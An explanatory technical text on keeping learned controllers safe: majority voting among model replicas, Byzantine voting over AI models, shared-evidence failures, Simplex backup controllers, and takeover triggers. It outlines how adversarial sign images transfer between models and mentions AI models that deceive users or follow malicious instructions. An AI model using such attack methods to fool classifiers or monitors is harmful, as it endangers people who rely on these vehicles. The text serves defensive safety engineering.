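An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a model fail. An attacker might change an image of a speed-limit sign too subtly for a person to notice, but enough that the model reads 80 instead of 30. The usual methods compute the small change to each pixel that would most increase the model's error. If the replicas are identical, they will all make the same error on the altered image.

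If the replicas use different models, the result depends on whether the attack *transfers*, meaning that an image made to fool one model also fools another. Models trained on the same data often learn to rely on similar patterns, which makes transfer more likely. Because attacks can transfer, an attacker may not need the vehicle's own model. They can train a substitute, make images that fool it, and try those on the vehicle. An attacker who has all the models can search for one image that fools them all. Error rates measured on ordinary images don't predict how well the vote will handle such an attack, because the attacker has deliberately made the models' errors coincide.

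Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, trained three different networks on the same photographs of German road signs. An attack that altered each image in one step lowered the accuracy of the networks' majority vote from 97.9 to 97.7 percent. An attack that took ten smaller steps, with the same limit on the total change, lowered it to 61.7 percent. The best single network scored 56.8 percent under that attack. On a second set of signs, one network alone scored 92.1 percent and the majority vote scored 91.0.

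Gao and colleagues do not specify which network they used to make the altered images, so their results can't show how well an attack on one network transferred to the others. The low score also doesn't prove that the errors were strongly correlated. Under the stronger attack, each network was right only about half the time on the German signs, and at that accuracy voting would help little even if the errors were independent.

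The voting rule greatly affected how dangerous the errors were. When all three networks disagreed, the majority voter used the answer of AlexNet, the least accurate of them. Under the ten-step attack, this voter made 338 errors that could cause a serious accident, such as misreading a speed limit. One network, EfficientNetB0, made only 118 on its own. Gao and colleagues also averaged the networks' probabilities, giving more weight to networks whose earlier errors had been less dangerous. This reduced the number of these errors to 48, with almost the same overall accuracy.

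### Byzantine voting over AI models

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose treating an unreliable AI model like a Byzantine computer, one that may send anything to anyone. The attraction is that the designers don't have to predict how a model will go wrong. It might break down, fall for a malicious instruction or deceive its users, and the other models could outvote it in each case.

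One paper suggests running 3*f* + 1 models to tolerate *f* bad ones, the same rule that applies to computers with Byzantine faults. Tolerating a single bad model therefore takes about four times the computing power. One model proposes an action, and the others exchange messages to confirm that they all received the same proposal. The system acts only if enough of them accept it. If too few do, another model takes over as proposer. The paper is a design proposal and includes no experiments.

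A Byzantine protocol ensures that the healthy participants reach the same decision, provided that at most *f* are faulty. If four copies of a model share a blind spot, all four are faulty at once and the guarantee no longer applies. A hundred copies would be no safer, because the protocol would tolerate at most 33 faulty copies and all 100 would be faulty. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge this problem, giving the example of an unfamiliar obstacle that confuses every identical model. They recommend models with different designs, training data and suppliers, and suggest adding a simple rule-based system for situations that all the neural networks might misjudge.

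When different models disagree, the designer still needs a way to decide which one to believe. In another example from deVadoss and Artzt, four of a car's five modules identify an object as a plastic bag, while the fifth identifies it as a person and votes to brake. The car drives on, which is right if the fifth module is wrong, but it would also drive on if only the fifth module had a clear view. deVadoss and Artzt recognise that a majority rule can miss a danger that only one specialised module detects. A designer could let any single module trigger braking, but then one faulty module could stop the car in fast traffic.

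### Voters that share their evidence

Models from different suppliers can also fail together because they rely on the same information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) makes this objection to groups of AI agents that vote on actions such as deleting a database. If all the agents read the same out-of-date report, their votes amount to one piece of evidence.

He and Yu measure this by the smallest number of underlying faults that could reach enough voters to approve an action. Suppose an action needs three votes out of five, and three of the voters use the same data feed. One fault in that feed could be enough, so the number is 1. Adding a sixth and seventh voter can't raise it while three votes are still sufficient, because the same three voters can still approve the action. To raise it, the designer has to give some of the voters different sources or require more votes.

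In a simulation illustrating the effect, three reviewers voted on unsafe actions, two approvals were enough to allow an action, and one of the evidence sources was corrupted.

| Reviewers | Evidence | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Shared | 97.3% |
| Different models | Shared | 96.8% |
| Same model | Separate | 6.7% |
| Different models | Separate | 6.7% |

The simulation modeled reviewers as random draws with preset error rates and used no real language models. The finding that using different models made no difference therefore follows from the assumptions. The simulation also left out faults shared by a whole family of models, which using different models is meant to catch. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks for testing real models but report no results from them.

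The simulation shows how separate evidence can expose a fault that shared evidence hides. Reviewers disagreed 25.8 percent of the time when they shared evidence and 90.8 percent of the time when they had separate evidence. In a car, a radar and a camera can provide separate evidence, since fog or glare that blinds the camera may leave the radar unaffected.

The replicas in a redundant set need identical inputs, so giving each one separate evidence conflicts with the design. A designer who wants protection against both broken computers and bad evidence may need two comparisons. Comparing identical replicas that receive the same inputs can reveal hardware faults, and checking their joint decision against a separate channel with its own sensors can reveal errors caused by bad evidence.

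Correlated voters can still be worth having. With *β* = 0.1, a second unit makes a total failure ten times less likely, compared with a thousand times if the units failed independently. Voting cut the coding agents' failures by two-thirds despite their shared mistakes. But a designer can't multiply the individual failure rates to get the failure rate of the system. If failures occur once in a thousand decisions, the designer can instead use tests to measure how often the voters fail together, but no practical test is long enough to verify a target of one failure in a billion hours.

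## How a non-learned backup controller keeps a system safe

A designer who can't test a learned controller for a billion hours can instead limit the harm its mistakes do. A simple backup controller takes control before the vehicle reaches a state where the backup could no longer prevent an accident. The safety proof then depends only on the backup and the rule for switching to it, so it holds even when every replica agrees on a wrong action.

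### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed this arrangement in the 1990s and called it *Simplex*. It was originally meant to let engineers test new control software on a running system. The primary controller performs better than the backup, but engineers have verified only the backup's safety. A *decision module* checks the system's state in every control cycle and selects which controller's command goes to the actuators. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still recommends this principle for learned controllers, but limits the backup's guarantee to a defined range of operating conditions.

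The decision module must act before something goes wrong, because vehicles have momentum. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

The recoverable region contains every state from which the backup can keep the system within its safety limits for as long as it has control. A state includes position, speed and anything else that affects what happens next. Engineers usually work with a smaller region that they have been able to prove recoverable. *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues) requires that this smaller region contain no unsafe state and that the system never leave it if the backup takes control anywhere inside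 it.

The safety argument rests on five premises:

1. The system starts inside the region.
2. From any state in the region, the backup keeps the system within its safety limits and inside the region.
3. The decision module passes on the primary's command only if the system will stay within its limits during the next cycle and end that cycle inside the region.
4. The decision module, the backup and the switch between the controllers always work, and work on time.
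5. The measurements and the model of the vehicle are accurate to within the margins that the designers allowed.

The proof is by induction over control cycles. Suppose the system is inside the region when a cycle begins. If the decision module passes on the primary's command, the system is still inside when the cycle ends, because the module has checked that it will be. If the module selects the backup instead, the backup keeps the system inside. The next cycle therefore begins inside the region. Since the first cycle did too, every cycle does, and the system never breaks a safety limit.

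The proof doesn't depend on how the primary chooses its commands, so the primary can be a neural network, four replicas with a voter, or a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can also change the primary without repeating the proof, which makes it much easier to retrain a learned controller.

The backup is assumed to always work, but it would fail if the primary crashed the computer they share. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* by dividing one chip into two isolated parts. A neural network ran under Linux in one part, and the backup and the monitor ran in the other. The monitor also switched to the backup if the network's output was late, which was a real possibility because the slowest output took 3.98 milliseconds in a 4-millisecond cycle. Isolation protects the backup from the network's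 software, but a fault in the chip could still stop both.

### A braking car

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle. The backup brakes at 6 m/s², the control cycle lasts 0.1 seconds, and the primary can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². A car with speed *v* that brakes at a rate *b* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*b*, so a state is recoverable if the distance *d* to the obstacle satisfies

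*d* ≥ *v*²/2*b*.

At 20 metres a second, this distance is 33.3 metres. But the decision module checks only once per cycle, and the primary might accelerate until the next check. The car would then travel another 2.02 metres and reach 20.3 metres a second, from which the backup needs 34.34 metres to stop. The module can therefore give the primary another cycle only if at least 36.4 metres remain. For a cycle of length *T* and a maximum acceleration *a*, the general rule is

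*d* ≥ *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/2*b*.

If 36.5 metres remain, the primary keeps control. Even if it then accelerates as hard as it can, the car has 34.49 metres left at the next check, which is enough for the backup to take over and stop it about 14 centimetres from the obstacle.

This guarantee fails if the braking figure is wrong. If the road is damp and the car brakes at only 5.5 m/s², it needs 37.5 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 21 kilometres an hour. At 4 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 42 kilometres an hour. In both cases the decision module applies its rule correctly, but the rule assumes stronger braking than the car achieves.

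The designers could assume a braking deceleration of 4 m/s² from the start. The backup would then have to take over if less than 53.5 metres remained, which on a dry road is 17 metres sooner than necessary. A 0.2-second delay in the brakes adds about 4 metres to the stopping distance at this speed.

### Finding the region for harder systems

A short formula gives the recoverable region for a car braking in a straight line. Engineers rarely find an exact formula for an aircraft or a walking robot, because many more quantities affect one another. They can instead use Lyapunov functions, reachability analysis, or simulations of the backup that run while the system is operating.

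#### Lyapunov functions

A *Lyapunov function* gives each state a number *V* that never rises while the backup is in control:

d*V*/d*t* ≤ 0.

*V* is rather like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction. A ball without enough energy to reach the rim will never leave the bowl. Similarly, if every state with *V* ≤ *c* is within the safety limits, those states form a recoverable region, because *V* can't rise past *c*.

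Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a weight on a spring with a damper. Its position *x* and velocity *v* must both stay between −1 and 1. They use the function

*V* = 1.2*x*² + 0.2*xv* + 1.1*v*²,

which falls at a rate of 0.2*x*² + 2*v*². Every state with *V* ≤ 1 is within the limits, so these states are recoverable. They make up only about 69 percent of the permitted states, though, and some of the others are recoverable too. For instance, a weight at *x* = 0.9 with *v* = −0.9 would settle without breaking either limit, but *V* is 1.7 there, so a decision module using this region would switch to the backup unnecessarily.

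Nesti and colleagues tried a region of this kind on real hardware, a motor-driven arm that balances an upright pole. The backup multiplied the errors in two angles and two speeds by fixed numbers to get a motor command. Its region was an ellipsoid,

**x**ᵀ*P***x** < 1,

where **x** lists the four errors and *P* is a table of fixed numbers. When someone pushed the pole hard enough, the monitor switched to the backup, which steadied it.

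The monitor checked only the pole's current state, although a guarantee requires predicting the state after the next command. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction to save computing time. They argued that the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region, and the shortcut never caused a failure in their experiments. They also simulated states on the edge of the ellipsoid while varying the model's parameters by 5 percent, and the backup recovered from all of them. These simulations are good evidence for the region they chose, but they don't prove that the backup can recover from every state in it.

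Finding a suitable function is often the hardest part. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) notes that engineers can calculate a backup controller and its switching rule directly for linear systems, but that no direct method exists for nonlinear ones. According to *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), one earlier method also needs a Lyapunov function for the primary controller, which is hard to find if that controller is learned.

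#### Reachability analysis

*Reachability analysis* calculates a set containing every state that the system could reach under the backup, allowing for uncertainty about such things as the wind, the brakes and the sensors. The starting state is recoverable if this set never overlaps the unsafe states. If a car's brakes deliver at least *b*ₘᵢₙ and its distance measurement is wrong by at most *e*, the condition is

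*d* − *e* ≥ *v*²/2*b*ₘᵢₙ.

A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 33.3 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². If its braking may be as weak as 5.5 m/s² and its distance error as large as 1 metre, it needs 37.4 metres.

For more complex systems, the program encloses the reachable states in simple shapes such as boxes. Each box also includes some states that the system can't reach, and this excess grows with each step. The region proven safe can therefore be much smaller than the region that is actually safe, which makes the backup controller take over unnecessarily.

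Maderbacher and colleagues reduced this problem by enlarging the proven region during operation. They simulated a racing car whose backup controller steers it towards the middle of the track and stops it. Whenever the primary controller was about to leave the region, the program tried to prove that the backup could recover from the new state. If the proof succeeded, the program added that state and its surroundings to the region.

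Calculating the first region took about 20 minutes, and each later proof took less than a second. The number of new proofs fell after the first lap and settled at about 40 a lap. Trying to cover a larger area with each proof reduced extensions from 2,945 to 803, but more of the attempts failed, and the backup took over 268 times instead of 123.

A proof that takes most of a second is too slow for a 0.1-second control cycle, but the car can use the backup in the meantime and add the result to the region later. The simulated car could change speed instantly, so the experiment left out braking distance, which largely determines whether a real car can recover.

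#### Simulating the backup online

The decision module can also simulate what the backup would do from the state that the primary's next command would produce. That state is recoverable if

*φ*(*x*ᵢ) ≥ 0 for every step *i* from 0 to *N*, and *x*_N is in *S*.

Here *φ* is the margin to the nearest safety limit, such as height above the ground, and *S* is a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe indefinitely. For the braking car, *S* could be the states in which the car is stopped in front of the obstacle.

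This method is usually less conservative than a region calculated in advance, since it accepts any state from which the simulated manoeuvre works. Its accuracy depends on the model, and errors can grow as the simulation extends further into the future. The program also checks only a limited number of moments, so it can miss a brief violation between them unless the designers add a margin.

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System works this way, with a human pilot as the primary controller. It predicts the path of a fixed recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system performs the manoeuvre. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues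 report that the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### Black-Box Simplex

A simulation of one manoeuvre doesn't require a backup that works from every state in a region. Mehmood and colleagues used this to remove the need for a verified backup. In their design, Black-Box Simplex, the decision module always stores one complete plan that it has already checked. Each cycle has four steps:

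1. The primary proposes a command.
2. The backup proposes a plan that begins with this command and is meant to end in a state that is safe indefinitely.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one.
4. The decision module sends the next command of the stored plan to the actuators.

If the module accepts the new plan, the vehicle carries out the primary's command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the vehicle continues with the last safe plan. The proof is again by induction. The vehicle starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces that plan only with another safe one, so the vehicle always has a safe plan to follow.

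The backup can therefore be wrong, or even be a neural network, without making the system unsafe. A poor backup only makes the module reject the primary's commands more often. The checking program and its model of the vehicle must be correct, so they, rather than the backup, have to be non-learned and verified.

#### Robots crossing a circle

In the first case study, simulated robots started around a circle and had to reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. Both controllers used numerical optimisation, which the researchers cut short to make them unreliable. With 12 robots, the module rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart. In a test with seven robots, allowing for uncertain measurements or disturbances added only about 2 milliseconds to the check on a laptop.

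The checking program accepted a plan only if the robots' final paths, extended as straight lines in their directions of travel, did not cross. This condition isn't quite strict enough. Suppose one robot moves right along a line at 1 unit a second, and another starts 10 units ahead and 1 unit to the side, moving directly away from that line at 0.05 units a second. Their paths never cross, but after ten seconds the robots are only 1.5 units apart. Such a case is unlikely in the case study because the robots were meant to spread outwards at the end of each plan, but the proof of safety requires a checker that rules it out.

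#### Neural networks in F-16s

The second case study used simulated F-16s that all flew towards the centre of a circle. The backup consisted of neural networks trained to imitate a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft. The researchers applied these networks to larger groups and set a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, three times the distance that counts as a near mid-air collision.

| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
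|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on wide detours. Black-Box Simplex let them fly closer to their direct routes. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while under Black-Box Simplex the aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

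The check for 15 aircraft would be hard to run in real time on the same laptop. The laptop simulated a single aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated 15 in turn, it would cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. A late check wouldn't endanger the aircraft, since they would follow the stored plan, but the primary controller would rarely be in control.

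### Where the obstacle's position comes from

In the braking example, the decision module needs the distance to the obstacle. If a learned vision system supplies that distance and misclassifies an overturned lorry as open road, the module gets no report of an obstacle and leaves the primary in control until the crash. The braking rule is hand-written, but its most important input comes from a trained model, so the backup is only partly non-learned. If the primary uses the same vision system, the same error makes both controllers fail, which is a common-cause failure.

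The F-16 system avoids this problem by using a stored map of the terrain, which works because terrain doesn't move. Cars and robots need sensors to detect obstacles, but the backup controller can have its own simple sensors.

Nesti and colleagues used a non-learned backup controller to keep a small wheeled rover safe. The backup used only a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and no camera images. An ordinary program reduced up to 300,000 points per scan to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees on each side. As an obstacle came closer, the backup limited the speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1 metre a second, and then stopped the rover. The researchers chose the two speed limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor sent a stop command within one 0.1-second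 cycle.

Nesti and colleagues validated the forward distances at the rover's top speed of about 3 metres a second. They made the side distances shorter because longer ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They considered this acceptable because the neural network could not command more than 1 metre a second. But the safety argument then depends on a property of the primary controller, and Simplex is meant to avoid that dependence. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed, the rover still finished the course without a collision, though this was only one test.

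#### A simple detector for cars

*Perception Simplex* applies separate sensing to cars. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe how its backup groups LiDAR points into objects by geometry, without any training. The detector is guaranteed to find an object at distance *x* if the object's height *h* satisfies

*h* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. The guarantee covers only whether something is there, not what it is.

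This inequality also limits the car's speed. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 metres. The detector is certain to find an object 0.7 metres tall from up to 50 metres away, but one 0.3 metres tall from only up to 10 metres. With the brakes and control cycle from the earlier example, the car could travel at up to 23.6 metres a second if it only had to avoid the taller object, but at only about 10 metres a second if it also had to avoid the shorter one. Simple sensing can therefore make the backup's guarantee easier to prove, but make the car much slower.

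Perception Simplex causes unnecessary stops. It has no information about lanes, so it may brake hard for a parked car in the next lane.

### Synergistic Simplex

Bansal, Sha and colleagues tried to reduce these stops by letting the learned system and the backup exchange information. When the backup detects an obstacle that the learned system missed, it first sends the obstacle's position to the learned system and requests a new plan. The backup brakes only if the new plan is also unsafe. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the backup checks the new plan before the car follows it.

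The exchange in the other direction, in which the learned system sends lane positions to the backup, is more controversial. Using these positions, the backup still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but only releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores anything farther away. Safety standards generally prohibit a safety system from using such unverified information.

Bansal and colleagues argue that assuming correct lane detection is acceptable here because a car needs it anyway. Without it, the car could drift into oncoming traffic whatever the backup did about obstacles. They prove that the original guarantee still holds if only obstacle detection fails. They also prove that the backup must not use anything the learned obstacle detector depends on, such as a shared step that prepares the sensor data, because one fault there could disable both.

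#### Results in simulation

The researchers tested the use of lane information in the CARLA driving simulator, running each system ten times in each situation. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed commands that the learned driver had given on an empty road.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane | Average time for completed routes |
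|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 seconds |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 seconds |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 seconds |

Both backups prevented every collision, and lane information removed most of the unnecessary stops. The learned driver in CARLA could not accept an obstacle position from the backup, so the researchers tested requests for a new plan in a different simulator, nuPlan. There, the car completed 29 of the 39 routes that had an obstacle in its lane. No test combined lane information with requests for a new plan.

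All the obstacles in the tests were stationary. The guarantee also covers vehicles moving away from the car, but not oncoming or crossing traffic. The researchers assumed that the sensors and lane detection worked, so the tests show that correct lane information can prevent needless braking, but they don't measure what happens when that information is wrong.

#### When lane detection also fails

Suppose a lane detection fault alone causes an accident 10 percent of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 90 percent of the time if nothing intervenes, and a lane fault misleads the backup half the time. If both faults occur together, the formulas in *Synergistic Simplex* give an accident probability of 91 percent for the learned driver alone, 10 percent for Perception Simplex and about 50 percent for Synergistic Simplex. In this case, Synergistic Simplex gives up much of the protection that the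 older Perception Simplex provides.

How much this matters depends on how often the two faults occur together. Lane and obstacle detection can both fail for the same reason, such as glare on the camera. Bansal and colleagues call them independent because neither uses the other's output, but in the CARLA tests one neural network produced both outputs, and outputs of the same network often share many of its layers.

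A backup with entirely separate sensing avoids this problem but stops more often. A possible compromise is to use learned lane information only when a simpler source, such as a stored map and a position sensor, confirms it.

### Stopping, holding and finishing the task

The backup also needs a safe state to end in. For ground vehicles and aircraft that can land vertically, this is usually standing still in a suitable place. Stopping requires little software and is fairly easy to analyse, since a stationary vehicle needs no further control.

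An ordinary aeroplane can't stop in the air, but it can circle. In the F-16 case study, the first stored plan had every aircraft fly in clockwise circles that didn't cross. A spacecraft can hold an orbit that keeps it clear of another craft. These states are stable but temporary, because an aircraft eventually runs out of fuel. Before then, a person or another system has to take over, or the backup must be able to land the aircraft.

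A third type of backup finishes the task. Hobbs and colleagues call it a *reversionary controller*, as opposed to a *recovery controller*, which only gets the system out of danger. Orion's backup, which can complete a re-entry, is an example. Such a backup needs navigation and planning as well as basic control, so it is harder to verify. Hobbs and colleagues recommend using a simple controller alone if it can do the whole job well enough, since a second controller and a switch add cost and parts that can fail.

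Sometimes no simple action is safe. A car that stops in a tunnel or on a railway crossing may be in more danger than one that keeps moving. On a motorway, braking can prevent a collision ahead and cause one behind. The designers then have to include the surrounding traffic in the state, and their safety proof depends on assumptions about how other drivers behave.

The recoverable region may also disappear suddenly. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of the car in the braking example, the car will still be travelling at 10 metres a second when it reaches them, even if it brakes immediately. The backup can reduce the harm but can't prevent the collision. The designers could avoid such cases by assuming that any area hidden from the car's sensors might contain an obstacle. At a blind corner with 20 metres of clear road, the same rule would limit the car to 14.6 metres a second.

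A rocket can't slow down and wait during launch, so it needs either a backup that can continue the flight or a separate way for the crew to escape.

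## When the backup takes over and how control is handed across

A backup controller has to take over early enough to prevent an accident, but unnecessary takeovers also cause problems. The trigger for the switch and the length of the handover are therefore important.

### Four triggers

A system can switch to the backup when its replicas disagree, when a replica stops responding, when the vehicle's state nears the edge of the recoverable region, or when a detector flags an input unlike the training data.

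| Trigger | Catches | Misses | Typical cause of a false takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas disagree | A broken computer that sends wrong commands | A mistake that every replica makes | Sampling, rounding or drifting memory |
| A replica falls silent | Crashes, missed deadlines, faults that a self-checking pair detects | Wrong commands that arrive on time | A slightly late message |
| State nears the edge of the recoverable region | Dangerous movement, whatever its cause | Obstacles that the sensors miss, errors in the vehicle model | A region drawn smaller than necessary |
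| Unfamiliar input | Some situations missing from the training data | Errors on familiar inputs, most hardware faults | An unusual input that the model handles well |

The first two triggers start a takeover only when the voter can't find a majority or the last replica stops. Silence is easy to detect because the monitor only has to check whether a new command arrived before the deadline. In Nesti and colleagues' balancing experiment, the monitor ran every 2 milliseconds, twice in each control cycle. A stuck program may keep sending the same command, so each message also needs a counter that changes only when the program finishes a new calculation.

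Disagreement between replicas is a poor measure of danger, because they can all output the same path into an overturned lorry, or output different but safe paths around an obstacle.

The distance to the edge of the recoverable region measures danger more directly, but the monitor has to check where the next command will take the vehicle. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, list three ways to do this. The monitor can simulate the next step, calculate every state the vehicle could reach in that step, or shrink the region by the farthest the vehicle could move. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, used the third method for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. Their simulations gave a region with a maximum deviation of 0.681 metres, which they reduced to 0.631 metres because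 the robot can move up to 0.05 metres in a control cycle.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs don't measure danger. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) calls unfamiliarity at best a rough proxy for error, because a model can succeed on an unfamiliar input and fail on a familiar one. Designers can also check directly whether the vehicle is in the conditions it was designed for, such as certain weather or places, or look for signs of failure in the model's outputs and internal values.

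*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors that compare a driving model's written reasoning with the path it plans. Monitors that described the path only relative to the car flagged 5 or 6 of 9 unsafe cases, but also 28 to 44 of 91 safe ones. With lane information added, they flagged more of the unsafe cases and fewer of the safe ones, but still raised 18 to 38 false alarms. Safety monitors that ignored the written reasoning flagged at most 4 of the unsafe cases.

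### Why most takeovers could be false

Real faults are so rare that even occasional false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose real faults occur at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour and harmless disagreements at 10⁻² an hour, and the system switches to the backup after either. The share of takeovers that answer a real fault is

10⁻⁵ / (10⁻⁵ + 10⁻²) ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive for an hour a day would have ten false takeovers a day and one real fault every 100 days.

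A more sensitive detector would not help, because the calculation already assumes that the system catches every real fault. Designers have to reduce the number of harmless disagreements or require more evidence before a takeover. Suppose a self-test confirms 99 percent of real faults and wrongly confirms 1 percent of harmless disagreements. Only about one takeover in 11 would then be a response to a real fault, and the system would miss one real fault in a hundred.

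Tests that contain too many dangerous cases can understate how often a monitor's alarms are false. In *Drive the Thoughts*, 9 percent of the cases were unsafe. If a monitor checked 100 such cases and flagged 6 of the 9 unsafe ones and 28 of the 91 safe ones, 6 of its 34 alarms would be correct. If only one case in 1,000 were unsafe, a monitor that flagged cases at the same rates would be correct in about one of every 460 alarms.

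Tests can also be too short to show that false alarms are rare. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that caught 29 of 31 failures of a perception network and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. With 95 percent confidence, this shows only that the false alarm rate is at most 3.6 percent per scenario. At that rate, a car that met ten such scenarios an hour could have a false alarm about every three hours. To show that false takeovers happen less than once in 10,000 hours, engineers would need more than 30,000 hours of driving without a false takeover.

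#### What a false takeover costs

A false takeover can cause an accident, for example if a car brakes suddenly on a clear motorway. Suppose every unhandled fault would cause a crash and the backup prevents every such crash. At the rates above, it prevents one crash per 100,000 hours. If one false takeover in 1,000 causes a crash, false takeovers cause as many crashes as the backup prevents, so it has no net benefit.

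Other false takeovers only end the mission, as when a delivery robot stops and waits for someone to collect it. Frequent interruptions also tempt operators to raise the threshold or turn the system off, which reduces protection against real dangers. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the development of the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, a pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. The designers ranked preventing collisions below the requirements to do no harm and not to interfere.

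A 1995 study tested when an automatic recovery would annoy pilots by having them fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can also select a smaller safety margin for low flying, so they don't have to turn the system off.

### From the alarm to the first backup command

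In a takeover, the system detects a problem, decides to switch, cuts off the old controller, starts the backup from the vehicle's current state and limits any sudden jump in the commands. The vehicle keeps moving throughout. In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 20 metres a second needed 36.4 metres when it could spend 0.1 seconds accelerating before the backup braked. If the whole handover takes 0.3 seconds, it needs

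20 × 0.3 + ½ × 3 × 0.3² + 20.9² / (2 × 6) = 42.5 metres.

If the designers allow only 36.4 metres but the handover takes 0.3 seconds, the car can hit the obstacle at about 31 kilometres an hour.

#### Detecting the problem in time

How early the monitor must act depends partly on how accurately it predicts the vehicle's movement. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) introduced steering faults into a wheeled robot's primary controller and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted. The robot again had to stay within 1 metre of its path. In a simulation that matched the monitor's model exactly, predicting one 0.05-second cycle ahead was enough.

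On the real robot, the same setting allowed deviations of 5 to 11 metres. The model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. With a lookahead of ten cycles, the robot still exceeded the limit in some runs, while 15 cycles kept it within 0.69 metres of its path. The tests also produced a false takeover lasting one cycle, when the planning software replaced the path and suddenly changed its curvature.

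A correct alarm is useful only if the backup can still help. *Dual Stress* (2026) replayed 85 simulated collisions with full braking from the moment the monitor raised its alarm, and the braking avoided 82 of them. The experiment didn't test braking at other times, so it doesn't show how much the alarm's timing contributed. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most of the remaining failures came after the backup had taken over. Dense traffic or the position of the route's checkpoints sometimes left the backup too little room to recover.

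#### Deciding and switching

The decision can take very little computing time. In Jäger and colleagues' 2026 system, it took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, in a control cycle of 50 milliseconds. Waiting for the monitor's next check, confirming the reading and building up braking force could therefore take up most of a 0.3-second handover.

Some monitors calculate the longest time the primary can continue before the backup must take over. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews one such method, called gatekeeper. If a car is travelling at a steady 20 metres a second, is 45 metres from an obstacle and needs 33.3 metres to stop, the time left is (45 − 33.3) / 20, or about 0.58 seconds. Gatekeeper leaves the primary in control while any time remains. If the handover takes 0.3 seconds, the designers would have to make the system switch while at least 0.3 seconds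 remain.

The primary must lose access to the actuators before the backup starts, or the two may send conflicting commands. In Nesti and colleagues' balancing experiment, the neural network could reach the motor only through a protected program, which could ignore the network's commands.

#### Starting smoothly

To take over, the backup needs the vehicle's current position, speed and actuator settings, which it can have ready if it runs continuously in the background. Running in the background can cause a problem, though, because many simple controllers add up past errors to correct a lasting disturbance, such as a steady side wind. While the primary is steering, the backup's commands have no effect, so this total can keep growing and cause a violent correction at takeover. Designers can avoid this by continually adjusting the total so that the backup's first command would match the last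 one sent to the actuators.

Even with the right starting state, the two controllers may issue very different commands. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) avoids a sudden change by blending the commands and adjusting the weight of each. But a blend can be worse than either command, as when two opposite swerves cancel out. Jäger and colleagues point out that blended control is difficult to prove safe.

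A simpler solution is to give the backup sole control and limit how quickly its commands can change. This also uses some of the safety margin. A car moving at 20 metres a second takes about 2 metres farther to stop if its braking force builds up evenly over 0.2 seconds than if it brakes fully at once.

### When the switch fails

The switch between the controllers can fail too. It can get stuck with the primary in control, so that even a perfect backup can't take over, or with the backup in control, so that the vehicle can't return to normal operation.

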